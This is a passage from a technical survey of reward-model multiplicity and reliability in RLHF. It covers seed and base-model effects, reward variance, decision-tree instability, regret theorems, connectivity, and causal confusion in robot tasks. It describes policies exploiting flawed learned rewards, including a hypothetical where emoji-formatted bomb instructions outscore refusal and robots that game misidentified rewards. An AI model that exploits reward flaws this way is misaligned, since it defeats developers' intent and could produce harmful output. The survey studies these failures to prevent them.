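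With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over roughly the first third, as the Llama-based model came to reward words such as "families" more and the Gemma-based model came to reward words such as "choice" more. The gap then stayed roughly constant and never closed.

The researchers then varied the amount of data, taking between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data shrank the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

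More data didn't close the gap for every base model. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between them and the Llama-based models remained even after 106,000 comparisons, and it seemed to widen during training on the Skywork data. The "love" and "freedom" models from the earlier paper also differed greatly, although their developer had used more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

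These experiments don't establish that the models they compare were equally accurate. Christian and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the reward models they trained. They describe the ten public models as performing similarly on RewardBench, but the models ranked from 3rd to 40th. The "love" and "freedom" models scored 88.4 and 90.9, so they would be in the same set of good models with a tolerance of three points, but not one. The controlled runs are good evidence that the base model affects what a reward model rewards, but weaker evidence about equally accurate models.

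They also measured only scores for single words and did not train any policies on the reward models. A policy could talk more about freedom than about love, but how much more would depend on the penalty, the prompts and the policy's own tendencies.

### Equal benchmark scores and unequal policies

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before naming the better of two answers. They compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They then used each one separately to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The policy's reward rose steadily in both cases, but its performance on independent tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

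Lai and colleagues looked for the explanation in the reasons the judges gave. A judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation, and counted how often a correct choice came with the wrong reasons.

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size and training, so many things could explain why one did worse. A second pair is more informative because Lai and colleagues trained both judges from Qwen3-8B with the same data and settings. They rewarded one whenever its choice was correct, and the other, R-Align-8B, only when its reasons were also right. In the table, HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 are two of the three benchmarks, and the last column is the trained policy's average score on eight tests. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

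| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Correct choices with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 59.0% | Collapsed |
| Trained on choices only (8B) | 72.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| R-Align-8B | 73.1% | 89.8% | 34.6% | 59.7 |

The last two judges were almost equally accurate, but the policy trained with R-Align-8B did better on six of the eight tests and worse on the other two. The two policies' averages differ by only about two points.

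Across all the judges tested, accuracy correlated with the policy's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of choices that were correct for the right reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures are rough because there were so few judges. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so a judge could score lower for giving a sound reason that those explanations left out.

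The result is still encouraging for inspection, because reading the judges' reasons revealed a difference that their accuracy did not show. But unlike the rules in a decision tree, a written reason may be plausible without describing how the network made its choice.

### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy also leaves out the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which measures how spread out the rewards are across the answers a policy is likely to give:

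$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 produces a reward variance of 0.25, while one that scores them 0.1 and 0 ranks them the same way but produces a variance of 0.0025. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In this example, the bound is about 4.6 times as long for the second reward model.

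Multiplying every reward by 10 would fix that example, and researchers often rescale reward models before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model's scores vary widely across answers the policy almost never gives but are close together for the answers it does give. Even if such a model ranks every answer correctly, the policy can still learn very slowly from it.

To test this, the researchers used ArmoRM as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained five reward models for the same policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, varying the share of training comparisons that used the policy's own answers rather than answers from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table omits one of the five models.

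| Comparisons that used the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The policy trained on the perfectly accurate model improved significantly more slowly than those trained on less accurate models with higher variance. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. That advantage faded with longer training, because the policy's true reward levels off sooner with a less accurate model and may then fall.

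The three models in the middle of the table are a good test of equal accuracy because their accuracies on the public answers, which developers would normally use to test them, are within a point of each other. Their variances are very different, and the reward being trained on rose fastest with the model that had the highest variance. The models also differed in accuracy on the policy's own answers. So a set of models chosen for their accuracy on a standard dataset may include some that are noticeably worse for the policy being trained.

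Some of this difference is in how fast the policy learns, not in its goal. The low-variance model ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did, so it would work just as well for picking the best of several samples, where perfect accuracy is enough. But developers usually stop reinforcement learning after a few passes through the prompts, so a reward model that leads to slower learning leaves them with a different policy.

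Razin and colleagues also proved that the best reward model can depend on the policy. They trained several language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for every language model.

### When the reward model and policy have different origins

*RewardBench 2* reports a similar result on a larger scale, from training copies of one policy, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models built from the same line of models and trained on similar prompts raised that average to around 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

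Large differences in accuracy had little effect on the result, which supports the third position. But the tests mostly measure skills such as mathematics and coding, so they would not show whether a policy had come to value freedom over love.

Reward models from a different lineage did much worse. Some of the highest-scoring ones, built from Meta's instruction-trained Llama instead of a Tulu model, barely improved the policy. A mismatch in training prompts also reduced performance. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the recipe for a good reward model and training a new one to suit the policy, instead of taking the top model from the leaderboard. An inspector who had approved the top model would then have to inspect the new one.

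Average scores can also hide differences in skill. Two reward models trained from the same Tulu model on different datasets averaged 63.5 and 66.7. The first scored 74.3 on spotting factual errors and 71.3 on spotting off-topic answers, while the second scored 62.9 and 93.7.

### Two accurate models that work differently inside

Equally accurate reward models can also reach their scores in different ways. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined Skywork-Reward, which has a single output, and ArmoRM, which has 19 separate ratings. The two are built on closely related Llama models. On a small set of diagnostic comparisons, they were right 93.5% and 94.2% of the time, respectively, so they can disagree on at most 12.3% of those comparisons.

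A reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum of its final internal state. Nadaf applied the same weights to the state after each earlier layer to see how the preference develops:

$$r^{(\ell)} = w_r \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b_r$$

where h^(ℓ) is the internal state after layer ℓ, and w_r and b_r are the weights and constant of the final step. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the preferred answer and the other one reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whatever the comparison was about. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and it varied much more from one comparison to the next.

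Nadaf also listed the ten parts of each network that contributed most to the reward. In Skywork-Reward, the lists for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity overlapped by 82% to 100%. In ArmoRM, they overlapped by 43% to 67%.

This is an example of structural multiplicity, but its cause is unclear. The two models learned from different data, and ArmoRM's design makes it more likely to treat different kinds of question differently. Nadaf also analysed ArmoRM using the plain average of its 19 outputs, whereas the model weights them according to the prompt, and this difference may explain some of the contrast.

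The parts that contributed most to the score often weren't the ones that had the largest effect when Nadaf replaced their activity with activity from the rejected answer. In one comparison in Skywork-Reward, the last layer contributed most, but replacing part of the first layer had the largest effect. Someone inspecting a large reward model could therefore misjudge which parts matter by looking only at their contributions, though Nadaf ran this test on only one comparison per category. The two models also seemed to differ on whether they reward confident wording and formatting, but two comparisons per trait are too few to rely on.

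### What caused the differences

The table below lists the comparisons that isolate one cause fairly well. It omits the contrasts between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B and between Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, because each mixes several causes.

| Cause | Evidence | Equally accurate? | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Eisenstein and colleagues | Yes, within about a point | Which answer scored highest |
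| Base model | Christian and colleagues, controlled runs | Not reported | Scores for words about values |
| Data | Razin and colleagues, three middle models | On public answers, but not on the policy's | How fast the trained reward rose |
| Design | Lai and colleagues, the two 8B judges | Yes, within 0.6 points | The policy's test results |

The same frozen reward model can train one policy well and another badly, so an inspector who finds no fault in it still can't assume that it is safe to use. The inspector needs to know which policy will train on it, and should examine its scores for answers that policy is likely to give.

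The base-model results are the strongest evidence against the claim that a reward model captures what people want. When two models learn from identical comparisons and one puts more weight on freedom than the other, the difference can't come from the annotators, so at least one model's values must come partly from elsewhere. An inspector can check for this by asking the base model the same questions to see whether a surprising preference was there before preference training.

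The results for seeds are the most relevant to the claim that a retrained model would be equally sound. Developers who retrain usually keep the same base model, so the appropriate comparison is between reward models with the same pretraining seed. Even with the same pretraining seed, two of the largest T5 models picked a different best answer out of 16 about 44% of the time. The faults they shared, such as the preference for lists, would probably recur with every new seed.

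## How stable the structure of a learned tree is

Decision trees are the usual choice for a readable reward model, but small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree. This affects how much a tree's rules reveal about people's preferences, and whether developers need to inspect the tree again after retraining.

Analysts often fit a series of models of different sizes and keep the one that predicts best. The idea that this procedure can be unstable comes from Breiman's *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (1996), which calls it unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that this commonly happens when many different models have similar accuracy, because a slight change in the data is then enough to change which one predicts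 best.

### How one clip can change a tree

Most tree-growing algorithms are greedy: they choose the best split at each step and never revise it. If two splits nearly tie at the root, a few examples can determine which one the algorithm picks. The root split determines which examples go to each branch, so changing it changes the data used to choose every later split.

Suppose a reward tree for landing a spacecraft learns from 20 clips, each one step long. A clip has an estimated return of 1 if people liked it and 0 if they didn't. The tree can split on speed or tilt.

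| Clips | Number | Liked | Liked after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and upright | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Slow but tilted | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast but upright | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast and tilted | 6 | 0 | 0 |

For each split, the algorithm adds up the squared differences between the clips' returns and the average return in their leaf, and it chooses the split with the smallest total. A leaf with n clips, of which people liked k, contributes k(n − k)/n. With the original data, splitting on speed gives a total of 1.79 and splitting on tilt gives 2.46, so speed becomes the root. If people had disliked one more of the slow, tilted clips, the totals would be 2.54 for speed and 1.80 for tilt, and tilt would become the root.

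If the tree can have three leaves, the algorithm adds one more split. The original tree then divides the fast clips by tilt, while the new tree divides the upright clips by speed. Their rewards are:

| Tree | Slow and upright | Slow but tilted | Fast but upright | Fast and tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, speed first | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| After one change, tilt first | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

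The reward for a slow, tilted landing falls from 0.92 to 0.11 because of one clip. A reader would conclude from the original tree that people don't mind a tilted landing as long as it is slow, but from the new tree that tilt matters most.

A fourth leaf would remove most of this difference. Both trees would then sort the clips into the same four groups, and the change would only lower the reward for slow, tilted clips from 0.67 to 0.33. So part of the instability comes from the size limit that makes the tree easy to read.

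In a large dataset, a single example rarely matters this much. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) trained a decision tree on 6,115 deaths to predict the broad cause of death from interviews with relatives or caregivers. When they left out one death and retrained, 0.2% of the tree's predictions changed on average. When they drew a new sample of the same size with replacement, which omits about 37% of the original cases, 32% of the predictions changed. A reward tree might likewise change little if one comparison were removed but a lot if developers collected a new set.

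### Measuring the distance between two trees

Those percentages describe predictions. Bertsimas and Digalakis defined a distance between trees to compare the rules themselves. They had in mind a doctor who has learned to trust a tree and then receives a version retrained on data from more patients.

They treat a tree as a collection of paths from the root to the leaves. Each path sets a lower and an upper limit on every feature and ends in an answer. For numerical features, the distance between paths p and q is

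$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2(u_j - l_j)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[k^p \neq k^q]$$

where u and l with a superscript are a path's upper and lower limits on feature j, u_j − l_j is the feature's full range, k is the answer, and λ is a penalty for different answers. For a feature with categories, the term is the share of categories that one path allows and the other doesn't.

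Bertsimas and Digalakis next pair the paths of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible. If one tree has more paths, each unpaired path adds a penalty that depends on how much of the features' ranges it covers. They then divide the total by 2^D(2D + λ), an upper limit for trees of depth D.

If we stop the two landing trees before their second split and label each leaf "good" or "bad", pairing "slow" with "upright" and "fast" with "tilted" gives a distance of 1 for each pair, or 2 in total. With λ = 2, the limit is 8, so the trees are 25% apart. Question order doesn't count, so two trees that reach the same groups and answers in a different order are 0% apart.

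Most distances are much smaller than the 25% limit. When Bertsimas and Digalakis randomly moved every threshold in a tree by up to 10%, the average distance was 1.5%. With shifts of up to 100%, it was 12.5%.

They also tested how replacing training data changes a tree. They trained a tree on half of a medical dataset, replaced between a fifth and all of those cases with cases from the other half, and retrained. They repeated this ten times for each of six datasets. The distance between the trees tended to grow as they replaced more of the data, but not steadily, which they attribute to the instability of trees.

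Some datasets give much more consistent trees than others. Bertsimas and Digalakis trained many trees on resampled data with various settings and recorded the first question in each. For patients with spleen injuries, the first question in every tree used the same consciousness score. For breast cancer, the most common first question appeared in only 39% of the trees. The spleen dataset had 35,954 patients and the breast cancer dataset had 569. Many of the breast cancer features also describe the size and shape of the same cell nuclei, so several of them could probably work almost equally well as the first question.

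### Choosing a more stable tree

Breiman's remedy for instability was to average many trees trained on resampled data. In *Bagging Predictors* (1994), he called instability the "vital element" that makes averaging improve accuracy. Edelhertz and colleagues found that averaging 500 trees reduced the share of predictions that changed under resampling from 32% to about 13%, but 500 trees are harder to read than one.

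Bertsimas and Digalakis therefore looked for a single stable tree. They trained one collection of trees on resampled versions of an initial batch of data, and a second on resampled versions of the full data. They measured the accuracy of each tree in the second collection and its average distance from the trees in the first. They discarded a tree if another was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. This left an average of about five trees per dataset, and the user can choose among them according to how much they value stability.

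The table compares the two extremes, averaged over the six datasets. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't.

| Tree | AUC | Average distance | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.800 | 4.1% | 55.9 |
| Most stable | 0.763 | 2.5% | 43.5 |

Stability improved by 38%, AUC fell by about 0.04, and the most stable tree was also smaller. However, Bertsimas and Digalakis measured the improvement against the same trees they had used to select the stable one, so the gain could be smaller on a fresh set of trees. Both trees in this comparison were also ones they had selected. On three of the six datasets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation.

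For reward models, this method would help developers avoid an unusual tree, such as one that depends on a few odd clips. Like averaging, it would not help with a fault that most of the trees share.

### Similar predictions from different rules

Trees can give stable predictions even if their rules change when they are retrained. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compared ordinary decision trees with representative trees, each of which summarises a random forest (a large collection of trees whose predictions are averaged). When the researchers retrained on different portions of the data, the representative trees split on nearly the same variables every time, while the ordinary trees varied substantially. Yet both kinds of tree gave about equally stable predictions.

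In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026) found a similar separation in 127 software engineering datasets. They trained 20 trees on each dataset with different random seeds, which also changed the examples each tree learned from. They counted the trees as agreeing on a case if the spread of their 20 predictions was less than 35% of the spread in the whole dataset. Better settings raised agreement from 2.9% to 13.7% of cases, but the trees' choice of features varied about as much as before. Each tree learned from only 20 to 50 labelled examples, which helps explain why agreement stayed low.

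Rayegan and colleagues conclude that unstable structure doesn't need fixing, because users act on a tree's recommendations. They also warn against treating the features in any one tree as the explanation for a recommendation. Their conclusion makes sense for software settings, but someone inspecting a reward tree reads its questions to work out what it will reward on new inputs. Two trees that agree on every clip can still reward a slow, tilted landing differently if no clip showed one.

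Edelhertz and colleagues quote a stricter principle from earlier work, that nobody should interpret parts of a model that aren't stable under appropriate changes to the data. This is good advice for drawing conclusions about people's preferences, but it is too strict for checking a frozen reward tree, because a policy will exploit an unstable rule in the tree just as readily as a stable one.

### Whether optimal trees are more stable

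An algorithm that considers the whole tree at once might be more stable than a greedy one, which never revisits a split. It would make no difference in the landing example, because the greedy algorithm already finds the tree with the lowest error among the four possible trees with three leaves, both before and after the change.

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Survival Trees*, tested the idea on trees that predict how long patients survive. Their algorithm revises one split at a time until no such change improves the tree as a whole, then repeats this from other starting trees and keeps the best result. They compared it with two greedy algorithms on 1,000 simulated datasets, each generated from a known tree. For each algorithm, they trained two trees on separate samples and scored how similarly the trees grouped 20,000 simulated patients.

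With more than 1,000 training patients, the optimal trees were the most stable. With 100 or 200, one of the greedy algorithms was the most stable because it grew smaller trees, which can differ in fewer ways. All three algorithms were more stable with 100 or 200 patients than with 500, but less accurate. Stability alone is therefore poor evidence that a tree is right.

The researchers also added random noise to the training inputs, and accuracy fell by similar amounts for all three algorithms. They describe their optimal trees as generally slightly more stable. That advantage might not carry over to reward trees, because each simulated dataset had a correct tree for the algorithms to approach as the samples grew, but people's preferences may not follow any small tree.

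### The evidence on reward trees

None of the reward-tree studies described so far resampled the comparisons and measured how much the splits changed. Bewley and colleagues come closest. Their algorithm regrows the tree from a single leaf each time new comparisons arrive, because extending the old tree had preserved poor early choices. They report that the rules still tend to stabilize, but they don't measure this. Each new dataset also contained all the earlier comparisons, so this is weak evidence about the rules a fresh set would produce.

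They also compared how their ten repeats for each task ranked the same 200 trajectories. The trees were about as consistent with one another as the neural networks were, except on the "following" task, where the networks were more consistent. In their later paper on aircraft handling, Bewley and colleagues add that the number of leaves changed similarly across the repeats. But two trees can have the same number of leaves and rank trajectories alike while splitting on different features. Each repeat also collected its own trajectories, so the repeats differed in more than their comparisons.

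One reason to expect instability is that changing a comparison can alter the estimated returns of whole trajectories, and therefore the credit for every step in them. With 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, each trajectory appears in only ten comparisons on average. Another reason is that some of the 30 flight features are closely related, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the horizontal distance to it, and could easily tie as splits. Swapping those two might barely change the reward, but Bertsimas and Digalakis's distance would treat them as unrelated splits.

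An experiment could measure this directly:

1. Take a fixed set of 200 trajectories and 1,000 comparisons. Draw 100 new sets of 1,000 comparisons with replacement, and train a tree on each with the same settings. Train some more trees on the original set with different seeds, to see how much variation comes from the algorithm alone.
2. Compare the splits by counting how often each feature appears at the root and measuring the distances between trees. Group near-identical features first, and replace the penalty for different answers with the difference in leaf rewards.
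3. Put the rewards on a common scale and compare them on the same inputs, including some that only a trained policy would reach. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) provides a suitable measure, called structural regret. It is the variance of the prediction at an input x across the trees T that the training procedure could produce:

$$R^{\text{struct}}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{T}\big(\hat{p}(x;T)\big)$$

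For a reward tree, the leaf reward would replace the predicted probability p̂.

4. Train three policies on each tree, so that chance in policy training doesn't look like a difference between trees. Measure their regret in the usual setting and in a changed one, as Kalra and Brown did by starting the cart at the edge of the track.

A full run of reward and policy learning took Bewley and colleagues 25 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, so 300 runs would take less than two weeks.

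If the policies differed widely, developers would need to inspect every retrained tree before using it. If the splits varied while the rewards and policies stayed the same, an inspector could still learn what the trees reward overall, but shouldn't treat the questions in one tree as facts about people.

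## What more or better preference data can guarantee

When too few comparisons leave many reward models equally accurate, collecting more helps only if the new comparisons can distinguish between the models. Collecting more largely worked for Christian and colleagues' Llama-based and Gemma-based models after about 100,000 comparisons. But more comparisons in the same proportions as the original ten wouldn't distinguish "reward correctness" from "reward length", and some differences between models remain even with unlimited data.

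### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when a low error guarantees a good policy. They take a distribution D of states and actions (for a chatbot, prompts and answers) and measure the average gap between the learned reward R̂ and the true reward R, as a share of the true reward's range:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right]\le \epsilon$$

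Regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. For a given error ε and regret limit L, D is safe if every reward model within that error leads to a policy with regret below L. One reward model that fails this condition makes D unsafe, even if training would almost never produce it.

The encouraging result is that if D gives every state-action pair some probability, there is always an error low enough to make D safe. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a sufficient condition:

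$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J_R}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here γ is the discount factor and range J_R is the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. The minimum is the probability of the rarest state-action pair. A chatbot can give so many different answers that some must be extremely rare in any dataset, which makes the required error too small to reach.

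The discouraging result starts from a fixed error ε. A data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then be right about almost all the data while being badly wrong about what this policy does.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and there are three possible answers. The rare answer comes from Fluri's summary.

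| Answer | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions in ordinary text | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is only 0.002, but the best policy under the learned reward always gives the emoji answer, so its regret is 1. Developers would need an average error below 0.001 to rule this out, because raising the emoji answer's score from 0 to 1 is enough to make it tie with refusal. A random test set of 1,000 answers would contain about one emoji answer.

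Developers who knew about the emoji answer could collect more examples of it, but there may be many other harmful styles, such as the same instructions in different languages. Fluri and colleagues proved that, for an allowed error of ε, every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no state-action pairs in common. With an error of 0.001, a thousand harmful styles are enough, because at least one of them must make up no more than a thousandth of the data.

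### What the penalty for drifting changes

All this assumes that the policy only maximises the learned reward. In the example, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy helps. If the starting policy gives the three answers in the proportions shown and the penalty strength β is 0.5, the trained policy gives the emoji answer only about 1.3% of the time.

But if the learned score for that answer were 5.3 instead of 2, the figure would rise to about 90%. The annotators' comparisons do little to prevent such a score, because only about 0.2% of answer pairs sampled from the starting policy include an emoji answer. A reward model could be wrong about all of those pairs and still have an average error below 0.002 in its predicted preference probabilities.

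Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this for RLHF. Data sampled from the starting policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer whose probability under that policy is low enough but not zero. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because most possible answers to any prompt are very unlikely.

For policies trained with a penalty, a low enough error also guarantees that training reduces regret, provided the data cover every state-action pair and the starting policy isn't already optimal once the penalty is included. But the error may again have to be impractically low.

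These theorems describe the worst case and don't estimate how often training produces such a reward model. Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The theorems are stronger evidence against treating a low average error as a guarantee.

### Which answers the comparisons connect

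Which answers are paired with each other matters, as well as how often each one appears. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual preference probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. If people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited data recover the right probability for each pair that annotators compared. For any other pair, the predicted preference depends on comparisons that link the two answers indirectly.

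Pukdee and colleagues measure how well the data support such inferences with a quantity they call connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test answers}}\big[f-g\big]}$$

Here f and g are any two reward models in the chosen class, and Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to the two answers in a pair. The numerator measures how much the models differ on the compared pairs. The denominator measures how much they differ on the answers developers care about, ignoring any constant added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. Low connectivity therefore means that two models can differ little on the compared pairs but much more on the answers developers care about.

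This example covers all reward models that are weighted sums of correctness and length. The test answers are equally likely to be correct or wrong and, independently, long or short. The original ten comparisons have a connectivity of 1.6, because two of them compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one. If only two comparisons in a hundred did so, connectivity would be 0.16. If none did, it would be 0, and no amount of such data would separate "reward correctness" from "reward length".

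Pukdee and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in learned score differences. The limit is inversely proportional to connectivity and, typically, to the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold drop in connectivity could take a hundred times as much data. Accuracy also depends on the margin, the gap between the true scores, because a small error can reverse the order of two answers with similar scores.

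To try this on real data, they trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests to chatbots.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
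| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity gave the least accurate models, which fits the theory. Both focus on safety, so they contain fewer comparisons like those in the test. But four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having lower connectivity. In tests on artificial data, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

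More data also can't correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. In another artificial test, with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't.

### High accuracy for the wrong reason

Connectivity is low when two features nearly always occur together. A reward model may then rely on a feature that merely accompanies the preferred outcome. Bewley and Lecue found this causal confusion in their RoboCar tree.

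*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem in reward models. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 324 trajectories by adding different amounts of random behaviour to a good policy. A program with access to the true reward then compared every pair, giving 52,326 comparisons per task. The researchers trained a neural network reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train a policy.

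| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training doesn't explain these failures, because each learned reward scored its own bad policy above the good one. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High speed correlated slightly with high reward in the data, and spinning took the robot far beyond the speeds in the original trajectories. In the feeding task data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting it close to the mouth, so the policy moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head.

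Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Many of the comparisons in the largest dataset reused the same behaviour, because it contained only 324 trajectories. In a simpler running task, the two larger datasets did produce rewards that roughly matched the true one.

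Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. A penalty for straying from the training data made things worse.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons as the policy changed. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten new trajectories from the policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, although the researchers call this test preliminary. Even when this approach produces a good policy, the reward model may not be reusable. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, reports that learned rewards can fail when used to train new policies from scratch.

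### Asking people why

A comparison shows which option a person preferred but not why. If someone prefers a longer, correct answer and adds "because it is correct", the choice supports rewarding correctness but not rewarding length.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a training method called ReCouPLe around this idea. A language model turns the stated reason into a vector ψ, and a second network turns each trajectory into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

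$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the reward from φ∥ explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the rewards from φ⊥ to be equal for the two trajectories, so that other features can't explain the choice.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on four tasks in which a robot arm had to move the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models that learned from images still preferred the correct trajectory.

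| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, each task separately | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Comparisons, all four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Comparisons with reasons, all four tasks together | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Training on all four tasks together helped even without reasons, probably because no single colour was right in every task. Adding reasons removed nearly all the remaining errors. The gains were smaller when the models received measurements of the scene instead of images, and on the pulling task the stricter version did slightly worse than training without reasons.

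Hwang and colleagues used those measurements on only two tasks, varying the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task. Models trained without reasons barely improved, while the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 91.3% on the picking task with colours swapped. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, it scored 78.3%, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task without reasons.

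A program supplied the reasons, and in the cube tasks it always gave the right one. People may leave out part of their reason or be mistaken about it. Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that good reasons could be expensive to collect.

### Choosing comparisons on which good models disagree

Developers can also ask for the comparisons most likely to separate the remaining models. They train several reward models, or sample them from an estimate of which models are plausible, and look for pairs of answers on which the predictions differ. The simplest method picks the pair with the most disagreement about which answer will win. Another picks the pair with the highest information gain:

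$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]$$

Here p_θ is the probability model θ assigns to the first answer winning. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for a coin toss. The second term makes the method ignore pairs to which every model assigns even odds, because the outcome wouldn't favour one model over another.

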